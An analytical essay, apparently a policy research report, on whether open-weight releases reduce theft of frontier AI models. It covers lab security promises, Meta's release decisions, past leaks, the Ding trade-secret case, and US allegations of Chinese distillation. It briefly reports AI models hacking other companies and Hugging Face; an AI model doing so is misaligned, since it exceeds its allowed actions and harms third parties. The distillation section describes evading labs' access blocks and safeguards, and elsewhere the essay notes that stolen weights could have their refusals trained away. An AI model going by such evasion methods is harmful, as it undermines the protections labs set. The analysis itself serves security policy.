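Labs don't always control when their models are released. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. When a government asks for such a delay for security reasons, it also gives thieves more time to steal the model before its release.

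A lab could make itself a less attractive target without releasing anything sooner by helping software makers fix their backlog of flaws. Lohn says AI can already help write patches, and that the hard part is installing them. Some systems can't easily be shut down or restarted, and a faulty patch can crash the computers it was meant to protect.

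## Do labs that release openly protect their best models less well?

If thieves turn to the models that labs hold back, how well labs guard those models matters a lot. A lab that has always released its weights may have spent little on security, and it may later train a model that it wants to keep private. Whether such labs have weaker security is hard to test because labs describe their defences only in outline.

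### Why might an open lab spend too little?

The simplest argument is that a lab loses less money from a theft if it plans to publish the model soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft would cost a lab $20 million in lost sales for every month until it publishes or replaces the model, and that a $30 million security programme would cut the chance of theft from 30% to 10%. If the lab plans to sell the model for 12 months, the programme saves it an expected $48 million and is worth buying. If the lab plans to publish the weights after two months, the programme saves it only $8 million. The programme pays for itself only if the lab keeps the weights private for at least seven and a half months.

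The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI follows similar logic. Companies that sign it promise to protect a model's weights until they publish or delete them, but this doesn't cover models weaker than one anyone can download. Moonshot could therefore end another lab's duty to guard an old model by releasing a better one. That makes sense for the old model, but a lab that relaxes its defences then has to tighten them again for the next one.

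Researchers' habits may also matter. RAND points out that algorithmic insights are hard to centralise because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Protecting them therefore depends on what hundreds of employees choose to say and write down. Researchers who are used to publishing their methods might find it hard to keep some of them secret. But closed labs hire from the same universities and from one another, so the difference in habits could be small, though nobody seems to have measured it.

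Security also takes time to build. In 2024 RAND warned that, if AI improved rapidly, protecting frontier weights would need investments "starting today". A lab that waits to improve its security until tests show that its new model is dangerous has waited too long, because the weights already exist and many engineers may have had access to them. An open lab could easily make this mistake, since none of its earlier models needed much protection.

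Closed labs have also underprotected their models, if the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is right. The speaker said that frontier labs were not protected against a state that made them a priority target, and that the field was not on track to have even the option of RAND's security level 5. The talk dates from the time of OpenAI's o3, so some labs may have improved since. But most frontier labs were already selling their best models then, and this evidently hadn't led them to build such defences in time.

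### Doesn't a lab guard whatever it sells?

A company can publish one model and still sell another. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 and Google publishes its Gemma models, yet both companies keep their strongest models private and earn money from them. In the example above, a lab that gives away a small model and sells a large one for a year still saves $48 million by buying the security programme. The programme could also protect the lab's customer records and unpublished methods.

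This reply works well for thefts by rival firms and criminals, who could take the lab's customers or demand a ransom, but less well for thefts by states. An intelligence service that ran a stolen model in secret might not reduce the lab's sales at all. If a theft cost the lab only $2 million a month, the $30 million programme would save it $4.8 million over a year, so even a lab that had never published anything would have no commercial reason to buy it. Most of the harm would fall on the lab's government and the thief's later victims. Labs therefore probably spend too little on stopping states whether or not they release openly, and openness should make more difference to how well they stop other thieves.

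Companies that publish their flagship models have the weakest commercial reason to protect their models, but even they may have something to guard. If Moonshot kept a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that it trained without reducing the model's hacking skills, a spy agency might well prefer that version to the published one.

Open labs may accumulate more unreleased material that they need to protect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes early research on training a model in modules, so that its developer can publish most of them and withhold the dangerous ones. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. If it worked for large models, an open lab that used it would have to keep the withheld modules secret for as long as they were dangerous.

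### What do the labs promise?

Many leading labs now publish a safety framework, a document about how they will handle dangerous capabilities in their models. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and noted that most efforts of this kind are voluntary. A promise is most useful for judging protection against theft when it specifies a security level or an attacker, because outsiders can then ask whether the lab meets it.

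Google DeepMind has been the most specific about the security its models need. The September 2025 version of its framework recommended defences in line with RAND's level 2 for models that could help substantially with weapons or hacking, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Anthropic instead listed the attackers that the security standard it adopted for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 aims to stop. These include criminal gangs, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or a state that singles the company out. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires "High" security for models with high-risk capabilities and lists the kinds of controls involved, but doesn't give a RAND level. In August 2025 xAI, which sells its best models and has published some older ones, said its defences could stop a motivated attacker other than a state.

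Companies better known for open models have promised less. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that the French developer Mistral had published only a framework for moderating what users type into its models. The paper adds that outsiders cannot verify whether any company follows its own framework.

Z.ai has thought hard about the risks of releasing a model. The company and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, which sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. To judge the danger, it should consider four kinds of potential users, from ordinary people who copy a published jailbreak to organisations with as much money and computing power as the developer.

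All four are people who already have the weights. Tse and colleagues give almost no guidance on keeping the weights from thieves, although a thief might want a red model whose release has been suspended. They may have left the subject to the general framework that their document accompanies, which covers developers' internal controls more fully. Even so, an open lab that followed their advice on suspending releases would need the same kind of security as a closed lab.

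Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU code promise to define which attackers their security should stop. Mistral has reportedly committed to the code, according to Özcan and colleagues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. So Mistral, which publishes many of its models, appears to have accepted a duty that Meta hasn't.

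### Do open labs get worse ratings?

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety work. The table gives the grades for their safety frameworks from its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026).

| Company | What it does with its weights | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keeps them all private | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Publishes some smaller models | C+ | C+ |
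| Google DeepMind | Publishes some smaller models | C+ | C |
| Meta | Published its best until 2025, then kept them private | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Publishes some older models | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | Publishes its flagships | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Publishes many models and keeps some private | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | Publishes its flagships | F | F |
| Mistral | Publishes many models and keeps some private | Not rated | F |

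The order in July fits the suspicion closely, since the companies that give away least have the best grades. Moonshot isn't in the ranking.

But these grades cover whole frameworks, and security is only one part of them. They also depend on what companies disclose, so a company with excellent security that said nothing about it would probably get a poor grade. For sharing information, Anthropic got a B+ in July, while DeepSeek and Mistral got a D-.

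Other differences between the companies could explain the order just as well. All three Chinese companies publish many of their models, and no American company in the table was publishing its best model in July, so the effect of openness can't be separated from that of country using these grades. Age could also explain the order. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the three companies with failing overall grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, come from three different parts of the world. All three were only about three years old. Size seems to matter less, since Alibaba is enormous and got a D-.

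A company can also change a good framework when it becomes inconvenient. According to Axios, the institute's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. A company could revise a security promise in the same way.

### What did Meta do when it stopped publishing its best models?

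Meta is the best available test because it went from publishing its best models to keeping them private, then partly returned to open release. Its country and parent company stayed the same, so comparing Meta over time avoids two of the problems with comparing different labs.

According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta had a safety framework while it was still publishing its most advanced models, but it hadn't promised to publish its assessments and didn't publish one for the open models it released in 2025. In July that year, Zuckerberg warned that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. On an earnings call the same day, he acknowledged a possible shift but played it down, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*.

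Meta changed course in April 2026, when it launched a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. Fortune (2026) described the model as mainly an in-house tool for now. Around the same time, Meta issued a second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in which it promised to publish a report with every major release, including an overview of how it protects the weights.

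The framework has three risk levels. For models at the lowest level, "moderate or lower", Meta says only that security measures "will depend on the deployment strategy". This is reasonable, since weights that are about to be published don't need guarding, but it is also how an open lab would behave if the argument about money is right. For high-risk models, Meta promises tighter control over who can access the weights and protection against theft and tampering.

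For a critical-risk model, the most dangerous kind, Meta promises to prevent theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Its promise for high-risk models has no such qualification, so its written commitment is weaker for the most dangerous models. Meta may simply be admitting that nobody can guarantee to stop a leading state, but that explanation fits the mention of commercial practicability less well.

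Meta also says that it cannot continue developing a critical-risk model under the strict access limits such a model needs, because developers have to work with the weights. The first version of its framework prescribed "Stop" for such a model. The second version replaced this with "Develop with Mitigations", under which Meta may continue development once it has tested safeguards that bring the risk down.

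Meta does not name a security level anywhere in the framework. It describes attackers only as internal and external threat actors, which could mean a lone employee or the Chinese Ministry of State Security. Most of the extra security starts after tests have put a model in a risk category, and Meta typically repeats those tests as training nears its end. Meta does promise baseline protection for all the frontier models it releases under the framework.

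Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from later in April, gives a little more detail about its security practices. Meta keeps a central inventory of its weights, scores each saved copy for sensitivity, and applies stricter controls to copies with higher scores. It limits who can read or alter the weights, has a central team to detect and investigate intrusions, and studies the attackers it might face. Scoring copies throughout a model's life should help with the problem of late security, because it covers weights that exist before the final tests. But Meta doesn't say how many people have access, or whether anyone outside the company has tried to break in.

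All this takes up less than a page of the report, which is more than 150 pages long, although the report's conclusion relies on it. Meta judged that Muse Spark without safeguards was probably high-risk for chemical and biological weapons. It released the model because it had trained it to refuse dangerous requests and had set up systems to monitor users. Meta didn't test what someone could do by maliciously retraining the model, because it assumed that users wouldn't have the weights. Anyone who stole the weights could train away the refusals and use the model unmonitored.

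By July the model had improved and Meta was selling access to outside developers. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) said that, before safeguards, the company could no longer rule out high risk in hacking either. But its account of weight security was now one short paragraph saying that Meta's approach was the same as in April.

A short description of security measures doesn't prove that they are weak. Meta has run some of the world's largest online services for years and presumably knows a lot about keeping intruders out, and a company has good reasons not to publish the details of its defences. But naming the attackers it expects to stop would reveal little, and Anthropic and xAI have both done so.

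Meta wrote more about security once it had a model whose weights it was not releasing. The Future of Life Institute also raised its grade for Meta's framework from D+ to C-. This supports the view that labs pay attention to protecting what they sell, but Meta may have been responding to a Californian law that has required large frontier developers since January 2026 to describe how they protect unreleased weights.

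### Meta's return to open release

Meta resumed publishing model weights on 10 August 2026, when it released the small Muse Glimmer and announced plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). On 15 October, it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Someone who stole Muse Spark 1.2 on the day of the announcement would have had about two months before a comparable model was freely available.

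Meta announced Muse Spark Open in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), but the news site AiSeek (2026) reports that Meta considered it less capable than Muse Wonder, which had come out three days earlier. If both the title and the report are right, Muse Wonder's weights weren't public. Meta therefore seems to have settled, for now, on releasing the weights of its second-best model and keeping those of its best private. OpenAI and Google do roughly the same, but Meta's open model is much stronger than theirs.

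Under this policy, Meta still has a reason to invest in security, because it always has a better model to protect. The longer each model stays private, the stronger that reason is. Muse Spark stayed private for six months before Meta published a model from the same family. In the invented example, six months is slightly too short for the $30 million programme to pay for itself by protecting one model, but long enough if the programme also protects the next one.

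Zuckerberg's views on distillation suggest that Meta may also do less than its rivals to stop others from training on its models' answers. Meta used distillation itself to make Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark. According to Chan and Ortutay, Zuckerberg wants to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", while the Trump administration has vowed to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models. We can infer little from this about how Meta guards the weights themselves, which outsiders can't observe.

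### What has leaked so far?

A lab's promises are poor evidence of how well its defences work. Accidents are better evidence, but there have been few, and they have happened both at labs that release models openly and at labs that don't.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted on the forum 4chan a link to download the weights. Meta had already sent them to many people outside the company, so nobody had to break into Meta to get them.

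Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when a user uploaded an unfamiliar model called Miqu to Hugging Face and people noticed that it answered much like one of Mistral's private models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. He seemed more amused than alarmed and suggested that the user might consider crediting Mistral. One would expect the head of an open lab to react this way if the argument about money is right, but he may also have had little to be upset about because the model was old.

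In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company. This case counts against the reply that ordinary commercial motives are enough to ensure good security. DeepSeek, which publishes its flagship models, had strong commercial reasons to protect its users' conversations but left them exposed.

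Anthropic has the best grades in the table and has never published the weights of a Claude model, but it accidentally exposed internal material twice within a week in March 2026. It first left nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible through its website's publishing system, including a draft announcement of Mythos, an unreleased model. A few days later, it mistakenly included about half a million lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant, in a public update. Anthropic blamed human error both times, and neither accident exposed any weights.

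Both leaks of weights came from companies known for open models, but this is limited evidence that open labs protect their best models less well. If a leak were equally likely to come from an open or a closed lab, two leaks would both come from open labs a quarter of the time. Both leaks also happened because the company had given its weights to outsiders, which labs that sell access over the internet seldom need to do. Giving copies to selected researchers or customers is risky for any lab, and an open lab is probably more willing to do it. The leaks don't show whether someone could have broken into either company's own servers.

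The other accidents were mistakes in setting up a database, a publishing system and a software package. They suggest carelessness under pressure to ship quickly, which is common across the industry. Labs of both kinds have also had trouble containing their models. Chan and Ortutay report that AI models had hacked other companies on at least three occasions, and that one of those models was Meta's. OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face.

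The known cases are also unrepresentative. The public learned of the two leaks of weights because people posted the files publicly, which an intelligence service would be unlikely to do.

The evidence that openness itself makes labs careless is weak. There is somewhat better evidence that several companies that publish their flagship models have said little about how they would protect one they decided to keep private. This matters to a spy only if such a company has a model worth stealing. Nolan reports that Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Meta a less attractive target however good its security is. If a poorly defended lab caught up with the leaders and kept its new model private, spies could get frontier weights without breaking into Anthropic or Google.

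## What have spies and rivals sought since strong models became free?

If free models had removed the reason to steal from closed labs, attempts should have become rarer, or thieves should have turned to things that open releases don't provide. Few public cases can test this. The table sorts the main ones by what someone took or tried to take.

| Began | Target | What someone took or sought | Could a free model replace it? |
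|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Google | Chip designs and data-centre software | No |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Employees' discussions of new methods | No |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Models' answers, to train other models (alleged) | Partly |
| 2025 | xAI | Source code and data-centre methods (alleged) | No |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Use of Mythos | Partly |

Nobody in these cases is known to have taken weights. Open release can't explain why the thieves in the first two cases chose other targets, because those cases happened before anyone had published a model close to the frontier.

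### Secrets that no download contains

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024 and said the hacker hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed the culprit was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

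We know much more about the Google case because it went through the courts. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and began copying confidential files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he took thousands of pages that prosecutors said described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models. Some were chip blueprints that Google hoped would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft. In 2023 Ding founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. According to Business Today (2026), prosecutors said Zhisuan's documents showed plans to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform for China's needs, and Ding also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

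A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that the theft was for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the trade-secret counts but threw out the espionage counts, because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. In his ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

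On 1 September, Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the American government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

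After the August ruling, the Ding case is better evidence of an employee stealing from one company to start another, though people often cite it as proof that China spies on American AI labs. It still shows that he found data-centre designs worth stealing. His company, Zhisuan, proposed to train large models, which required a working cluster of thousands of chips, and no open-weight release explains how to build one. Free weights can substitute for stolen weights, but if anything they make this knowledge more valuable, because someone who can download a strong model gains more from knowing how to run and retrain it cheaply.

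American labs have accused one another of seeking the same kinds of secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly taking confidential files on its Grok models before moving to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had hired away xAI staff to get source code and methods for building data centres quickly. OpenAI denied it. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but let xAI revise it, finding that it described the actions of former employees rather than misconduct by OpenAI. Five days before the first suit, xAI had published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year. It was evidently willing to release an old model while going to court over how it built the new ones.

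No publicly known break-in at a frontier lab in 2026 clearly involved a state. The closest case is a weakly supported suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The most detailed allegations are that companies took models' answers.

### What the American agencies allege

In their 8 September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had made millions of requests to variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies also wrote that distillation was the core of how these companies develop AI.

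The alleged method starts with getting around American labs' block on customers in China. The companies bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", and through cloud providers and other intermediaries that hide the customer's identity. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a lab blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers, in case the lab had noticed them and was deliberately sending worse ones, as the agencies recommend. One aim was to get a model to write out its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before the answer, which is more useful for training than the answer alone.

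Anthropic accuses Alibaba of a campaign that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, according to a wire story carried by the radio station WDEZ. That is about 850 exchanges per account per day, far more than a person could type. Fortune (2026) reports that earlier in the year Anthropic had described a network that ran tens of thousands of accounts at once. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live conversations with their own customers to Claude and trained on its replies. If that is true, both companies valued Claude's answers to their customers even though they had strong models of their own.

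Some details in the agencies' advisory are wrong or at least confused. The agencies list Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. All three came out in August or September 2025, but DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may have merged several campaigns into one. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. These problems don't show that the main accusation is false, but they are a reason not to rely on any single item in the lists.

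### How the accused replied

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story ABC News published as *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). As of 10 September, neither the companies nor China's foreign ministry had publicly answered the specific allegations, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

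Earlier, in July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who noted that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. Xian said the accusation would mean that Moonshot had trained a new frontier model in 15 days, and called this "Guinness World Record stuff".

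The joke is only partly sound as an argument. Fable first went on sale on 9 June, three days before the government order that led Anthropic to switch it off, so Moonshot could have started collecting answers earlier than Xian implied. A lab can also add another model's answers during post-training, after the long main training run. Post-training alone turned Kimi K3 into the much stronger K3.1 Pro in about three months. So the dates make it very unlikely that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable, but they don't rule out that Fable's answers improved it in the last few weeks of its development.

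China's Ministry of Commerce responded on the companies' behalf in July, saying that the accusations lacked any actual evidence or legal basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the advisory, it called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and threatened "resolute countermeasures" against any sanctions, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li complained that the agencies had provided no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). That is mostly fair about what the agencies published, since outsiders can't check a list of model names.

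### Is distillation theft?

There is a respectable case against the complaints about distillation. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao, an AI governance scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes distillation as a widely used technique whose legal status is ambiguous, and notes that American firms have used similar methods on one another. Xiao thinks Washington has recast a technical and commercial dispute as a matter of national security. Fudan University researchers similarly read an April White House memorandum on distillation as a new round of technology controls. Several AI experts quoted by Shen said that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. Anthropic is also awkwardly placed to complain. Fortune noted alongside its complaint that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their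 books from pirate libraries to train Claude.

The agencies concede that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to false accounts, resold access and the evasion of safeguards, and the rule they cite most plainly is the labs' terms of use. The Chinese comparison with American firms is weaker than it sounds, because DeepSeek-R1's licence expressly allows companies to train on its answers, whereas a Chinese company has to get around a ban to train on Claude's.

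Courts and diplomats care a great deal about whether this counts as theft, but the answer matters less for working out what rivals want. A company that goes to this much trouble to get something presumably values it.

### Why did companies with free models want closed ones?

All six accused companies have published model weights, and several are among the world's leading publishers of open-weight models. So if the allegations are broadly true, the strongest version of the substitution argument, that a good free model ends all interest in closed ones, is wrong for rival firms.

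The distillation cases don't rule out a weaker claim, that free models have prevented some thefts of weights. Distillation is cheap and carries little risk, since a company that loses an account can buy another and nobody goes to prison. A free alternative could make an expensive break-in pointless while leaving a bulk subscription well worth the money. We can therefore infer little from the record of distillation about how many thefts of weights free models have prevented.

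Distillation may also have replaced some break-ins. A firm that can get much of what it wants from a model for the price of a subscription has less need to steal the weights. If so, distillation campaigns could become more common because theft had become less attractive. Distillation would reduce the incentive to steal only those models that are on sale.

Finally, the lists of targets also include models below the frontier. Moonshot allegedly used GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model from 2024 that the best free models had clearly overtaken by the time the campaign began in 2025. StepFun allegedly used GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are also budget models. Perhaps the companies wanted large amounts of clean training data and didn't need a top model to write it. MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code to write and check its own software, and even tried to trick the program into operating as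 if it were a MiniMax product. Some of the activity the agencies describe may just be engineers using the tools they liked best.

Competition among open developers probably adds to the demand for frontier labs' secrets, since each developer can already download what the others have published and has to find an advantage elsewhere.

### What do open labs hide?

Two press reports from early 2025 suggest that companies that publish their weights also have secrets to guard. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported in March that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely, and that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding their passports.

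DeepSeek had published R1's weights two months earlier, with a paper on how it had trained the model. Anyone could already download the weights, so keeping engineers' passports makes more sense as a way to protect what they know, such as failed experiments and plans for the next model.

The travel restrictions may have had motives besides secrecy. According to the Journal, officials also feared that the United States might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. A government might also restrict travel to stop foreign companies from hiring its best researchers, even if those researchers knew no secrets. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither showed that a foreign spy had approached anyone at DeepSeek.

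### What East Germany gained from spying

Nobody can measure how much stolen secrets have helped an AI company. Economists have estimated how much they helped East Germany, because its spies kept excellent records that became available after the state collapsed. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without the technology East Germany stole from the West between 1970 and 1989, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

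An earlier version, Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), describes the data and method at length. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, logged each item its informants sent back, with the date, the source's code name and keywords for the content. The database, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, holds 189,725 items of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants. The economists used the keywords to sort the items into 16 industries. About two-thirds of the items they could classify concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.

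They then compared these flows with total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. In simplified form, their equation was

*Change in the West's lead over three years = β × (secrets received ÷ East German output) + other factors*

The other factors were patents, the size of the initial lead, and anything specific to each industry and each period. β was negative, as it should be if spying helped. A one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of secrets narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points.

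This correlation could be misleading if, for instance, the Stasi had sent more spies into industries that were about to catch up anyway. So Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only changes that the Stasi was unlikely to have planned. One version predicted the flow of secrets from where informants had already been working in 1970. Another used the loss of productive informants, many of whom had probably retired or changed jobs. Both gave somewhat larger effects than the original analysis. Glitz and Meyersson also checked 18 other developed countries without access to the stolen secrets, and found no general sign that those countries had gained on West Germany in the same way.

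The returns were much larger near the technological frontier. β was −0.388 in the quarter of cases where East Germany was closest to the West, −0.128 and −0.065 in the next two quarters, and indistinguishable from zero in the last. This is probably because engineers must already be fairly advanced to use a stolen design.

For AI, this suggests that stolen methods would help a strong lab more than a weak one. This may not hold for weights, since using them takes less skill. If openly released models and published papers bring more engineers close to the frontier, more of them will be able to use a stolen method.

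In the same working paper, Glitz and Meyersson expected spying to help most in industries where East Germany had the most trouble importing foreign goods, since theft would then be the only way to get the technology. They found no evidence of this. Spying was about as useful where trade was relatively open, perhaps because stolen know-how helped East German firms get more out of the products they could buy. In this case, a legal alternative did not noticeably reduce the returns to espionage, though the estimates are imprecise and a foreign machine tool differs from a free AI model.

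The returns were also so high that a partial substitute would hardly have reduced the incentive to spy. Glitz and Meyersson estimate the benefit in 1988 at about 7.3 billion Deutsche Mark. A former head of the foreign intelligence service gave its annual operating budget as 13.5 million Deutsche Mark plus 17.5 million of the much less valuable East German marks. The economists advise caution with these figures, and the budget may leave out salaries. Even so, 1% of the estimated benefit would have covered the stated budget more than twice.

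East Germany was a planned economy under a trade embargo, and it had years to exploit a stolen design, whereas an AI model loses its lead in months. Its successful spying also had a drawback, because industries that received more secrets went on to file fewer patents of their own. In electronics, the Stasi's favourite target, the gap with the West still grew, though by less than it would have without the spying.

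### Why the cases can't show the cause

Most successful espionage stays secret. Glitz and Meyersson note that West Germany exposed very few of the informants who stole industrial secrets. Without the surviving database, historians would have had to assess the operation from those few, just as we now have to assess spying on AI labs from the cases that have been exposed. The judge considered Ding's theft feeble, but according to the 2024 indictment, he had been copying files for more than a year before Google noticed. A competent intelligence service would presumably be harder to detect.

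Even a complete count of incidents would be a poor measure, because some incidents matter far more than others. Of the items it graded for quality, the Stasi rated only 2.8% "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. One conversation with the right engineer could likewise matter more than the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

Victims and governments also choose which cases to reveal. OpenAI kept its 2023 break-in quiet for over a year, until reporters found out. Anthropic can report only the operations it detects, so better monitoring would produce more reported cases even if the number of attempts stayed the same. The American agencies published their advisory a few weeks before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI, and the Chinese companies have their own reasons to stay silent.

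The hardest problem in judging whether open release discourages theft is that closed models became more valuable during the same years that open ones improved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best closed model in 2023 was worth $100 million to a thief and a free one supplied $20 million of that value. By 2026, those figures are $1 billion and $800 million. The free model's share has risen from 20% to 80%, but the gain from theft has also risen, from $80 million to $200 million. Theft attempts would probably increase, and someone counting them might conclude that open release had done nothing to discourage theft, even though the gain would have been $1 billion without it.

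## Does openness calm or sharpen rivalry between states?

Too few cases of espionage are public to show whether openly released models have made the United States and China less wary of each other. The record on the atomic bomb is longer. One of the scientists who worked on the bomb argued that complete openness could prevent an arms race, and the American government tried a much more limited form of openness.

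### What Bohr asked for

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who fled his occupied country in 1943 and joined the Anglo-American bomb project, wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, while there was still enough trust to negotiate controls. Aaserud, in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, describes how the effort failed. Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and hardly got to explain himself. Roosevelt was encouraging in August, but when the two leaders next met, they decided to look into Bohr's activities and make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians, and Churchill wrote that Bohr "ought to be confined".

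Bohr later made the argument public in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). Several countries had begun studying atomic weapons in secret because they feared being left behind. To prevent a secret arms race, he argued, openness had to cover "military preparations" as well as science, and every major industrial and military project had to be open to international control. He thought this was practical because making the explosive material took such distinctive industrial work. He also recognised that governments were unlikely to agree without a guarantee of security for all.

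An open-weight release provides very little of this. Moonshot chooses what to publish and when. Nobody gains the right to inspect its data centres, let alone those of the Chinese army, and its American rivals don't have to give anything in return. A more useful argument for advocates of open release is Bohr's view that the countries that were ahead should offer openness first, because the offer would do good even if others refused it. But he meant an offer of mutual openness, which is different from publishing something and hoping others will follow.

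The best evidence for Bohr's view came almost forty years after his letter. Between 1986 and 1989, the Soviet Union took a series of initiatives that opened its nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to international scrutiny. In a talk for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credited these initiatives with helping to end the nuclear arms race. Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted to end the race, so the openness may have been partly a result of better relations, but it still let outsiders see the programmes that worried them.

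### What the Smyth Report gave away

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released a history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. According to the Nuclear Museum, it described the secret laboratories and factories and the basic physics of the weapon. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, explains that the project's leaders published it for two reasons. The scientists wanted citizens to know enough to make decisions about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, feared that its secrets would leak out bit by bit unless the 500,000 or so people who had worked on it knew clearly what they could discuss. They could talk about anything in the report, and everything else was still secret.

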